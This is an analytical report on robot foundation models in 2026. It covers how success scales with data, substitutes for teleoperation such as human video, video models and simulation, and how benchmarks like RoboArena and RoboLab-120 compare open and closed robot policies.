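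In a 2024 study summarised by Sartor and Thompson, Lin and colleagues trained policies for single tasks and found that how well they generalised depended more on the number of different places and objects in the training data than on the number of demonstrations. The exponents for places and objects ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so doubling their number cut the error by 27% to 44%. Doubling the data in general cuts it by 17% at Sartor and Thompson's average exponent. The finding that variety matters more agrees with the DROID experiments on variety of scenes. Generalist has recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, while DROID covers 52 buildings, so part of Generalist's lead may come from its range of settings. A rival could narrow that part of the lead with fewer hours of recording if it collected data in more places.

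### A public curve up to 20,000 hours

The nearest public counterpart to Generalist's experiments comes from Robbyant, the robotics arm of the Chinese company Ant Group. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, which Robbyant pretrained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Robbyant published the model's weights, code and benchmark recordings, but its list of releases does not include the pretraining recordings.

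Wu and colleagues trained versions of their model on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data and tested them on 25 tasks with three kinds of robot. On each robot, success rates rose throughout the range and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours. This supports Generalist's main claim with a design that others can inspect, and it measures success rates instead of prediction errors.

But the robots still failed most of the time. On a larger benchmark of 100 tasks, after 130 demonstrations of each task on each robot, LingBot-VLA had an average success rate of 16.9%, compared with 13.0% for π0.5 and 7.3% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. Robots had three minutes per attempt. About half of the movements in the tests were not among the 100 most common in the pretraining data. The gap between these scores and Generalist's 99% is probably due more to the choice of tasks than to the models. A company that can pick three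 tasks and tune for them will score far higher than one that tests 100 tasks in the same way.

GR00T N1.6 did badly on most robots but matched π0.5 on Galaxea's R1 Pro. Wu and colleagues attribute the match to the large amount of data from that robot in GR00T's pretraining. That would favour companies that have the robots to collect such data.

Other teams have also found smooth curves. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people and found that the error fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, while robots' success rose with the amount of data. *IronMind* (2026) found a similar pattern between 250 and 10,000 hours. The error fell by 0.058 with each tenfold increase and showed no sign of levelling off.

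This pattern is a logarithmic law, but over a twentyfold range of data a power law *D*^(−α) with a small α fits almost equally well, because it is close to 1 − α ln *D*. The two laws give different answers far outside that range, where the logarithmic law would eventually predict an error below zero. The curves are therefore good evidence that more data still helped at 20,000 hours, but poor evidence about what happens at five million.

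Adding demonstrations of a single task can soon stop helping. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120, but was 82% with 160. Between 30 and 120 hours, the failure rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, a power-law exponent of about 1. Extending that trend would have predicted about 12% failures at 160 hours, but the robot had 18%. The paper attributes the remaining failures to situations that arise only when the robot acts on its own. More expert demonstrations don't cover these situations, but human corrections during the robot's own attempts do. By contrast, *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that failures continued to follow a power law on three precise tasks, including inserting a peg.

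### From prediction error to success

GEN-1 increased the training data from 270,000 to 500,000 hours, a factor of 1.85, which under the scaling formula cuts prediction error by about 12% at α = 0.2. The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, or 36-fold. If failures followed the same law, α would have to be nearly 6, about 20 times Sartor and Thompson's average. So either Generalist's other changes caused most of the improvement, or a small cut in prediction error can produce a large gain in success.

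Some of the second effect is to be expected, because a job consists of many steps and one bad step can ruin it. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the robot fails each one independently with the same probability:

| Failure rate per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 82% |

Halving the failure rate per step from 10% to 5% triples the number of finished tasks. A steady, modest improvement in each movement can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

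This may explain why people in the field disagree about whether returns are diminishing. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said of the π0.7 model that capabilities "are going up more than linearly with the amount of data", according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. He reasons that once a model starts recombining skills from different tasks, it can use each new skill in many combinations. Physical Intelligence calls π0.7's results, such as the laundry folding on a new robot, the first signs of such recombination. That is a reason to expect faster gains, but a few new abilities in one model are not enough to show that capabilities grow faster than linearly with data.

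A rival with 1.9 times the leader's error per movement may be far behind on long jobs but almost level on short ones. Most university laboratories test short tabletop tasks, so a company's lead could be larger than academic benchmarks suggest.

### GEN-1.5, Skild's S1 and learning from one example

In August 2026, two companies reported that large-scale pretraining had made their models capable of in-context learning, or doing a task from an example in the input without fine-tuning.

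Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. When prompted with one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small parameter updates, based on five minutes of recordings per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. GEN-0's tests had used 5.6 hours, so a useful robot now needs far less task data. The company says it did not train the model to learn from examples and that the ability emerged from pretraining alone.

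GEN-1.5 had been in training for more than eight months, and its prediction error was still falling. Generalist did not disclose the size of the dataset, and it changed the architecture and algorithms during that time. The improvement therefore reflects everything the company did and can't be used to make a new estimate of α.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a better-controlled experiment. Skild trained two versions of a model on the same data, with the same compute and nearly the same architecture. One took instructions in words and the other took a video of someone doing the task. The company repeated this with datasets from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. With 100,000 hours of data, the version given words reached 9% on tasks absent from the training data, and the version given video reached 66%.

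The datasets were the same size, so the sevenfold difference came from the method. How much a company gains from an enormous dataset on unfamiliar tasks could therefore depend heavily on its method. A university could copy the method if Skild published it in full, though the effect appeared only at scale. On familiar tasks with 1,000 hours, word instructions worked better, at 53% against 43%.

Skild's percentages are success rates per step, and a person intervened after a failure so that the robot could try the later steps. At 66% per step, a robot working alone would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. The numbers come from Skild's own private benchmarks.

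Skild AI also measured how many demonstrations a single example can replace. The version with word instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of each new task to match the video-prompted version, and with 2,000 it surpassed it, reaching 86%. Skild also cites a 2026 study by Oh and colleagues, including Skild's Deepak Pathak, which found that when local demonstrations are plentiful and cover the task well, a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model. Private data therefore gives a large advantage to anyone who wants a robot to learn many jobs quickly, but a small one to a laboratory that has studied a single job for a year.

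In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026), a roboticist who writes a newsletter, considers these among the most exciting robotics results of the year. Paxton credits three start-ups, Generalist, Skild and Rhoda, and the open research of Ant Group's Robbyant team, so at least one group that publishes its work reached a similar ability at about the same time. Paxton also observes that developers often have to train robot models specifically to use examples, which differs from Generalist's account of GEN-1.5.

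### Whether data still limits the leaders

Generalist AI described its 270,000 hours of data under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In a later essay, Generalist (2026) argued that the shortage of robot data is temporary, and that with half a million hours it could now pursue research questions without worrying about the shortage. The clearest evidence is that the company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, while most other developers start from a pretrained backbone. The essay calls vision-and-language training a "crutch" for developers who lack robotics data. If other companies follow, universities and companies will no longer start from the same public backbones, and the companies' lead will grow.

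Generalist's own results make it hard to take the heading literally, because more data would not help a developer that was no longer limited by it. Generalist's error fell with every increase in data, and in August 2026 the company still could not see where the curve would flatten. It also kept collecting data. Skild AI, which trained on up to 100,000 hours in its experiments, wrote in the same month that robot data "remains scarce and expensive", and that it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar on collection. Even 500,000 hours is only a twentieth of the lowest estimate of what a general-purpose robot needs.

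The two positions are compatible if they use "limited" in different senses. Generalist has enough data to train a multi-billion-parameter model without starting from another developer's pretrained model, to compare kinds of recordings, and to reach 99% on selected jobs. Neither it nor anyone else has enough to build a robot that can do any household task without local recordings. GEN-0's model-size experiment indicates that data is no longer the only limit at this scale, since further gains also require larger models and more compute. Epoch AI's conclusion that compute was not holding robots back applied to developers with far less data.

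Generalist's reliance on wearable devices makes a permanent lead less likely, because a rival can catch up without buying thousands of robots. At Chinese prices, recording and preparing 500,000 hours of gripper data would cost roughly $40 million to $55 million. Skild, several Chinese companies and any large technology company could pay that. A university laboratory would need a cheaper kind of recording that teaches a robot nearly as much.

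## Substitutes for robot demonstrations: human video, video models and simulation

Developers can reduce the number of robot demonstrations they need by filming people doing the work, starting from a model trained on ordinary web video, or training a robot in simulation. These substitutes usually cost much less per hour than teleoperation, but they all still need some real robot data. They do not help universities and companies equally, because filming people mostly requires spending on wages, while video models and simulation mostly require spending on computing.

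### Recordings of people at work

The most useful human video for robots is usually egocentric video, filmed by a camera on the worker's head that keeps both hands in view. A model trained on it learns how objects look while someone handles them and which hand movement tends to come next. The video doesn't include measurements of these movements, so software has to estimate them. It locates the wrist and finger joints in three dimensions in every frame and treats the change from one frame to the next as the action. A further step, retargeting, converts the hand's pose into joint angles for a particular robot hand.

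Another method needs no hand tracking. A network compresses the change between two video frames into a short code, called a latent action, and the policy learns to predict these codes. The policy then learns from a small set of robot recordings which motor command each code stands for. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews the evidence on egocentric video, notes that the LAPA model, trained on human video in this way, outperformed a VLA pretrained on the Bridge robot recordings.

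*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) provides the clearest test of how much human video helps. It compares five versions of a robot model pretrained with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of egocentric video. Everything else was the same, including the robot data, simulated data, number of training steps and fine-tuning demonstrations. Each version attempted four dexterous tasks on real robots, 20 times per task. Success rose with every addition of video, and the first quarter of the video already brought a substantial gain. With only 80 attempts per version, any single increase could be luck, but five equally good versions would finish in exactly this order only once in 120 experiments.

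*Motus2* (2026) reports a larger effect on harder tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb and attaching an eraser. The developers fine-tuned several models on the same robot demonstrations and gave each 100 attempts. π0.5 failed every time, and so did a model that started from Wan, a general video model. A version that first trained on egocentric video succeeded in 51% of attempts. Adding a stage of training on robot data between the video training and the fine-tuning raised that to 84%, so robot data still accounted for a large part of the result.

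*HubEgo-100K* summarises an experiment called EgoMimic, in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 an hour with the robot. A policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, against 74 for a policy trained on three hours of robot data. At those rates, the mixed set held about 1,670 demonstrations and the robot-only set about 405. The first policy benefited from four times as many examples, even though a human example is probably less useful than a robot one.

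The DexWild project collected human recordings in 93 environments. Its policy, trained on these and robot data, succeeded in 68.5% of attempts in unfamiliar places, nearly four times the rate with robot data alone. But the policy got worse when the share of human data was too high. A policy still needs robot recordings to connect what it has learned to the robot's own body.

Researchers disagree about how much robot data a model needs to learn from human video. Physical Intelligence found that human video helped a model more when its pretraining had included more varied robot data. On a task of sorting eggs by colour, extra robot data in pretraining stopped helping after about 60% of the dataset when the company fine-tuned the model only on robot recordings, but kept helping when fine-tuning also included human video. This favours companies that already have a large robot dataset, because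 they get more out of each hour of human video.

Other developers use human video earlier, in pretraining, and find that it can substitute for robot data there. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites the HumanScale study, in which human data could outperform the same number of hours of robot data. Dyna Robotics went furthest, pretraining its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours of human video and no robot footage. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the best average success rate across all 14 tasks was 53%, and that much of the press coverage led with a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90% on a single manufacturing task. Dyna has not released the model's weights.

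### Video models and how they move a robot

The web holds far more video than anyone could film for robots. A network that learns to predict the next frames of a video has to learn how cloth falls, how a cup tips and what a half-finished task looks like. This doesn't teach it to control motors, so developers have to get robot movements from it some other way.

One approach is to generate a video first and work out the movements afterwards. The humanoid maker 1X does this with its NEO robot, as 1X's *From Video to Action* describes. The model generates a clip of the requested task, and a second network, an inverse-dynamics model, takes the frames and estimates the movement that leads from each to the next:

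*a*ₜ = *g*(*o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

Here *o*ₜ is the frame at time *t* and *a*ₜ the movement. 1X needed 400 hours of robot data to train this second network. That data can be easier to collect than ordinary demonstrations, because clumsy or failed movements show the link between frames and motors just as well as successful ones.

A world action model predicts video and actions together, without the second network. It can learn to predict video from any footage and actions from robot recordings. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* describes a related model that the start-up Rhoda AI trained on hundreds of years of web video. The model can learn a new task from as little as 20 hours of robot data.

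### Praxis-1 and the comparison with teleoperated video

Runway, known for its video generators, made the strongest claim for web video. Its world action model, Praxis-1, has 27 billion parameters, about eight times as many as π0, but it is a mixture-of-experts network and uses only some of them at each step. Runway announced the model in September 2026 and released its weights in November.

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of teleoperated robots, using 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of either. Runway then fine-tuned the models and measured how far from the target the robot put an object down, over 93 pairs of evaluations. With 1,000 hours, the average error was 16.1 cm after web video and 16.0 cm after robot video. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, estimates from Runway's chart that the errors with 10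 hours were about 18.2 cm and 18.6 cm, respectively.

Runway concludes that web video matches teleoperated video, and that the limit on a good policy becomes how much general video a model can learn from. The experiment is too small to support this firmly. Each average for web video has a standard error of about 1.1 cm. If the robot-video average is about as uncertain and the two are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

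√(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 cm

The true difference could therefore be as much as about 3 cm either way, so the test could have missed a gap larger than the 2.1 cm improvement from a hundredfold increase in web video. By the same calculation, that improvement could itself be due to chance. Testing both models on identical cases would allow a more precise comparison, though probably not precise enough to settle the question.

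The errors are also large. A robot that aimed for the middle of a dinner plate and missed by 16 cm would put the object on the table. The largest model in the comparison used 1,000 hours of video, while Runway's argument is about models that use far more.

The comparison also covers only the video. Teleoperation also produces exact records of the robot's movements, which are much of what developers pay for. Runway's result suggests that the video alone is no more useful than web video, but not that developers can do without the movement records. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a test with Google's RT-1 robot, which did not appear in the model's original training data. Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on a simulated benchmark, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy, but only after Runway had fine-tuned Praxis-1 on that robot.

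### V-JEPA 2, Cosmos and GR00T 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, needs less compute than video models that predict every pixel. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes its content, and learns to predict the missing parts of a video in that form. Meta pretrained it on over a million hours of internet video. The robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned from less than 62 hours of DROID recordings how these numbers change when a robot arm moves.

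V-JEPA 2-AC has no policy in the usual sense. The user gives it a photograph of the goal, and it searches for the movements whose predicted result comes closest:

minimise ‖*P*(*z*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) − *z*(goal)‖

*P* is the learned predictor and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are candidate movements. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and searches again. Meta used this method to pick up and place objects with Franka arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

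Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate the full video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA prepared 20 million hours of raw footage and trained the first family on 10,000 H100 GPUs over three months. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of V-JEPA 2-AC at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model that Meta fine-tuned on DROID at 1.4 × 10²⁴, about 60 times as much.

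NVIDIA has since merged video prediction with control. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes one family of models for language, images, video, audio and actions. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), the models can also produce training data for other models, including joint angles and gripper positions, and depict events that are dangerous to stage, such as robot collisions.

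GR00T 2, which NVIDIA introduced in November 2026, is a world action model built on the video model Cosmos. Its training data includes 100,000 hours of egocentric human video that NVIDIA has made public. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 averaged 71% success over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Without any demonstrations of the tasks, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. Completing a task once is a weak test, because a robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

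If the 95% figure holds on other people's robots, recording the local demonstrations for a task could take a few minutes. The main cost would then be pretraining, which NVIDIA has already paid for.

### Simulated demonstrations

Simulation avoids the problem of missing actions because software generates every movement and records it exactly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has made the largest public attempt to train robot arms this way. Its paper *MolmoB0T* describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations totalling 5,704 hours, or about 12 seconds each. They cover eight types of task in more than 94,000 indoor scenes, with more than 11,000 objects.

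A planning program, rather than a person, steered the simulated robots. The simulator stores the position of every object, so the program can calculate a grip and a path to the target. Ai2 records the movements and the simulated camera images, then repeats the process with different objects, lighting and camera positions. The policy learns to act from only the images and the instruction, since a real robot has no list of exact object positions.

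This method is called domain randomisation. If training covers enough kinds of kitchen, a real kitchen should fall within the variation the policy was trained on. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that the team was betting that diversity would overcome the difference between simulation and reality. The policy transferred to two kinds of real robot, one of them mobile, without real-world training data, and completed tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. Ai2 contrasts this with Google's RT-1, which needed 17 months of teleoperation.

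The tasks involved rigid objects and hinged ones, such as doors. Ai2 did not try inserting a peg in a hole, folding cloth or pouring liquids, which it named as open problems. Its later work uses real recordings again. Ai2 released its MolmoAct 2 model together with more than 700 hours of demonstrations on two-armed robots, according to The AI Economy's *Ai2's MolmoAct 2 Steps Out of the Lab and Into the World*.

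### Why simulated contact differs from real contact

Simulators are accurate about where things are and much less accurate about what happens when they touch. Take a robot that lifts a 300-gram mug between two fingers. Friction holds the mug up as long as

2*μN* ≥ *mg*

where *N* is the force of each finger, *μ* the coefficient of friction and *mg* the mug's weight, about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator assumes *μ* = 0.5, each finger needs 2.9 newtons. If the real mug is slippery and *μ* is 0.3, each finger needs 4.9. A policy that learned to squeeze with 3.5 newtons will lift the simulated mug every time and drop the real one.

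Randomising the friction helps with the mug. If training includes values of *μ* down to 0.2, the policy has to squeeze with at least 7.4 newtons to succeed in every case, and that force also lifts the real mug. Squeezing harder than necessary could ruin a strawberry, though. Randomisation works best when one firm movement suits all the variations, as is often true of rigid objects.

Tight fits cause another kind of error. Many simulators let solid objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, like a spring. An overlap of a tenth of a millimetre does not matter when a robot puts down an apple, but in a hole with a tenth of a millimetre to spare, it can let a simulated peg slide in at an angle that would jam a real one. Cloth is even harder to simulate, because it bends everywhere and touches itself in many places at once.

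Walking robots are less affected by this, which is why companies train humanoids to walk almost entirely in simulation. Manipulation is also harder to learn by trial and error. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand learned to hammer a nail. It learned nothing when the researchers rewarded only success on the whole task. With rewards for intermediate steps, it took 50 hours of training and learned an awkward grip that would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction poorly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours.

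Simulators have improved since Ai2 limited itself to rigid objects. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0, released in November 2026, is a free program for training simulated robots. It works with a physics engine called Newton that models cables, cloth and soft objects. Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 ran a test of dexterous manipulation up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version. The company MicroAGI used Isaac Lab and Newton to train GR00T 2 by reinforcement learning to swap Ethernet cables with an inexpensive YAM arm. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that run these simulations, so it has an interest in their success, but cable swapping is the kind of contact-heavy task that Ai2 left out. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed remain less optimistic about simulation than Krishna.

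NVIDIA also published software that turns video of people into simulated robot demonstrations. A developer could film a task once and generate thousands of variations in the simulator, though these would contain the simulator's errors in modeling contact.

### Who gains from cheap substitutes

AI News calls Ai2's approach a "different economic model". Teleoperation costs roughly $110 to $130 per usable hour at a busy Chinese station, so 5,704 hours would cost about $630,000 to $740,000. If a GPU simulates robots only in real time, simulating the same hours would cost about $8,600 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. A university laboratory could afford even ten times that. The engineers' time to build the scenes and planning programs costs more than the GPU time, but Ai2 has published its pipeline, so other laboratories do not have to repeat that work.

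The argument that video pretraining favours large companies relies on different numbers. The table's two costs for single models are minimums, because they convert Epoch AI's estimates at the same price per GPU-hour and assume that an A100 always runs at its top speed. The figure for the Cosmos family assumes that the whole cluster was busy for 90 days, and NVIDIA's newer H100s would cost more to rent than A100s.

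| Data or model | Resource | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,704 hours of simulation | 5,704 GPU-hours, at real-time speed | $8,600 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 20,600 GPU-hours | $31,000 |
| 5,704 hours of teleoperation in China | Operators and robots | $630,000–740,000 |
| 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model, with DROID fine-tuning | 1.25 million GPU-hours | $1.9 million |
| Whole first Cosmos family | 21.6 million GPU-hours | $32 million |
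| A million hours of human video | Recording and preparation at Chinese prices | $90–120 million |

One server with eight A100s would need about 107 days to train V-JEPA 2-AC and 18 years to train the Cosmos model. If Runway is right that general video is now the limiting factor, the developers with the largest clusters and video collections will make the best policies. Those include Runway, NVIDIA and Google, which owns YouTube, and none of them needs a fleet of robots to begin. Developers would then compete to train the largest video model instead of hiring the most operators, and universities are no better placed to do that. Rhoda AI raised $450 million to pursue web-video pretraining, according to The Robot Report.

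The cost of human video also depends on compute. Preparation accounts for $75 million to $105 million of the last row because people check and label much of the footage. A company with good tracking software can automate most of this work, while a laboratory without it has to pay annotators or use less video.

Universities, however, can avoid the largest cost by building on a video model that someone else has trained, just as OpenVLA's developers built on Llama 2. Praxis-1, Cosmos 3 and GR00T 2 all have open weights. NVIDIA has also published 100,000 hours of human video, which would cost $9 million to $12 million to record and prepare at the same Chinese prices. Academic groups are also training their own video models for robots. In the *Large Video Planner* project, a team at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained a model that plans by generating video. The team reports that the model consistently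 beat leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, and it is releasing the model and its dataset. Stanford researchers published *OpenWAM*, a framework for world action models that lets others combine different ways of predicting video and actions.

These projects make it unlikely that only large companies will do video pretraining. Universities would still depend on companies for the largest backbones, and they could not easily test which footage those backbones should learn from. A university could run a comparison like Runway's, which stopped at 1,000 hours, but repeating it at a million hours, with enough trials to detect a 2 cm difference, would take a budget closer to NVIDIA's.

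## How far open models trail closed ones, and how anyone can tell

Companies have recorded far more robot data than universities, so their best models should be better, but it is hard to say by how much. The simulated tests that most researchers use are too easy to separate good models from very good ones, and the companies with the largest private datasets have mostly kept their robot models out of independent tests. The public rankings therefore mainly compare downloadable robot models. In autumn 2026, closed language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were run on several of the independent tests and did surprisingly well.

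### Tests that small models already pass

LIBERO, one of the most common tests, consists of simulated tabletop tasks. Developers train a model on demonstrations from the simulator and then count how often it succeeds there. Reuss, who reviewed the field in October 2025, expects a decent VLA to exceed 95% on three of LIBERO's four parts and to reach at least 90% on the fourth, which has longer tasks. A small, well-tuned network with no internet pretraining can do as well, so LIBERO scores cannot be used to measure what a company gained from its private data.

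Small differences near the ceiling also mean little. Suppose one model succeeds in 98% of 500 attempts and another in 99%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.99 × 0.01/500) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

Chance alone could easily produce the one-point lead.

In CALVIN, another simulated test, a robot arm gets five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number it completes before its first failure. In the most informative version, developers train on three simulated tables and test on a fourth. Reuss considers an average above 4 to be standard and one above 4.5 to be state of the art.

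Small models do well on CALVIN too. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model*, compared 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of their own VLA. The small version completed an average of 3.65 instructions out of five, and the large one 3.75. The small version completed all five in 50.6% of sequences, compared with 43.5% for OpenVLA, which has 14 times as many parameters. The team, from four Chinese universities, also tested a small model on two tasks in another simulator. It succeeded 38% and 39% of the time after training on a variety of that simulator's own tasks, and 20% and 18% of the time after large-scale pretraining on many robots. The team concludes that such pretraining is not essential. That may be true when the test closely resembles the available training data, but a household robot will rarely work in such familiar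 conditions.

High simulation scores also do not guarantee success on a real robot. OpenVLA-OFT scores near the maximum on LIBERO, yet it did worse than a small, locally trained policy in the OpenEAI developers' household tests.

### Reuss's case for a hidden gap

Reuss's model, FLOWER, had the best results on every version of the CALVIN benchmark. At a robotics conference in autumn 2025, Google demonstrated its closed model Gemini Robotics on a wide range of new tasks, with arbitrary objects and instructions worded in different ways. Reuss thought FLOWER was nowhere near that level. Reuss's claim that open models trail company models in zero-shot tests is hard to check, because few papers include such tests.

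Reuss attributes the gap partly to companies having better data, more staff and more robots. Many doctoral students, including Reuss, test their ideas in simulators because they lack the time and robots for large trials.

The difference is hard to see because scores bunch near the ceiling and most papers test models in simulation or after fine-tuning on local demonstrations. Reviewers at major conferences expect those comparisons, so a student who spends a year on zero-shot tests may have less to show them. Researchers submitted 164 papers on VLAs to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, up from nine the year before. Reuss was surprised by how few of the 164 dealt with collecting or selecting data.

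Reuss also counters that research findings are different from model performance. A laboratory may discover a better way to represent movements even if its own robot remains clumsy in an unfamiliar kitchen. This is a good defence of academic research, but it does not narrow the gap between open and closed models.

The conference demonstration is weak evidence of the gap's size because nobody published a count of successes and failures. Reuss's other evidence was RoboArena, an independent ranking on real robots, where only one outside model came close to Physical Intelligence's own.

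### How RoboArena ranks robot policies

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that seven universities ran together, each with the same Franka arm setup as the DROID project. An evaluator requested two policies from a central server, which picked them at random and did not name them. The evaluator arranged objects, typed an instruction and ran the policies one after the other from nearly the same starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice.

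A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A computer finds the abilities that best fit all the recorded choices. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty and for which kinds of task suited each policy, because two policies look equally good on a task that neither can do.

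RoboArena checked its method by running all seven policies on all 612 tasks, a total of 4,284 attempts. Blind pairwise comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from this full set than conventional testing at a single site did. RoboArena has since grown, and its public records held 3,883 evaluation sessions by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

The latest published standings are from June 2026. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* gives the top three:

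| Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.6 | Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou | 1,924 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | NVIDIA | 1,881 |
| DreamZero | NVIDIA | 1,763 |

These ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Spirit's 43-point lead over Cosmos3-Nano-Policy implies that it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two, and its 161-point lead over DreamZero implies about 72%.

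The lead was also uncertain because Spirit had taken part in few comparisons, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* That month, RoboArena's maintainers announced that they had found evidence of manipulation and had changed their procedures (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). It Can Think also reports that some teams had volunteered as evaluators and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

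Unfinished comparisons can change ratings a great deal. If two policies are equally good but evaluators abandon half of the comparisons that one of them is losing, that policy keeps 50 wins but only 25 losses out of every 100 comparisons. Its win rate rises to 67%, equivalent to a lead of about 120 rating points, nearly three times Spirit's lead over NVIDIA.

RoboArena's first pool contained only publicly available policies. In June 2026 the top places still went to companies that publish models. Spirit AI has put its vision-language-action model on GitHub, and NVIDIA has released the Cosmos 3 weights. Gemini Robotics, GEN-1 and π0.7 were not among the top three. A company could enter a closed model without sharing its weights, because RoboArena's evaluators only connect to a remote server. Until a company does this, the standings cannot show how far open models trail closed ones.

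### RoboLab-120 and its new leaders

NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 is a simulated test of 120 tasks, but it avoids LIBERO's main weakness. According to *RoboLab*, by Yang, Dagli and colleagues, it is meant for policies trained on real-world data, with none from the simulator. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab-120's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's.

When Runway released Praxis-1 in November 2026, it reported a success rate of 46.2% on RoboLab-120. FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9%, NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%. Each model made 1,200 attempts, so the margin of error on the difference between Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action is about four points either way. Praxis-1's lead of 3.3 points could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over π0.5 is too large for that.

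By early December Praxis-1 was fifth on the leaderboard NVIDIA publishes. The table compares it with some of the other entries, including on the most complex tasks.

| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | World model | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
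| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Cosmos3 Nano | World action model | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 0% |

A language-model agent uses a language model to interpret the scene, choose actions and control the robot through software tools. AMP1 also receives depth images, unlike Praxis-1, so part of AMP1's lead may come from better sensing. Another entry, Cosmic, combines conventional motion planning with learned models. It has only about 350 million parameters but scored 42.3%, almost the same as FLUX 3 Action, which has 7 billion.

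None of the 21 entries on RoboLab-120 is a version of Gemini Robotics, GEN-1 or Skild's S1, and the newest Physical Intelligence model on the list is π0.5, from April 2025. The ranking therefore does not measure the strongest closed robot models. NVIDIA designed and runs the benchmark and also competes on it, though running the tests itself makes it harder for other developers to submit inflated results. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

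Cheaper tests may soon let more laboratories check their models. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* describes a test in which a video model generates what would happen when a policy acts and a second model grades the result. Across eight policies, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's. However, the eight policies differed widely in ability, which makes them easy to rank, so this is weaker evidence that the method could separate two policies of similar ability.

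### Closed language models on real robots

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test that includes closed models. The National University of Singapore leads it with partners including Hugging Face. It tested five downloadable VLAs, including NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, π0.5 and Ai2's MolmoAct2, against three closed language models, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Over 41 days, operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. The models had no training on the specific tasks.

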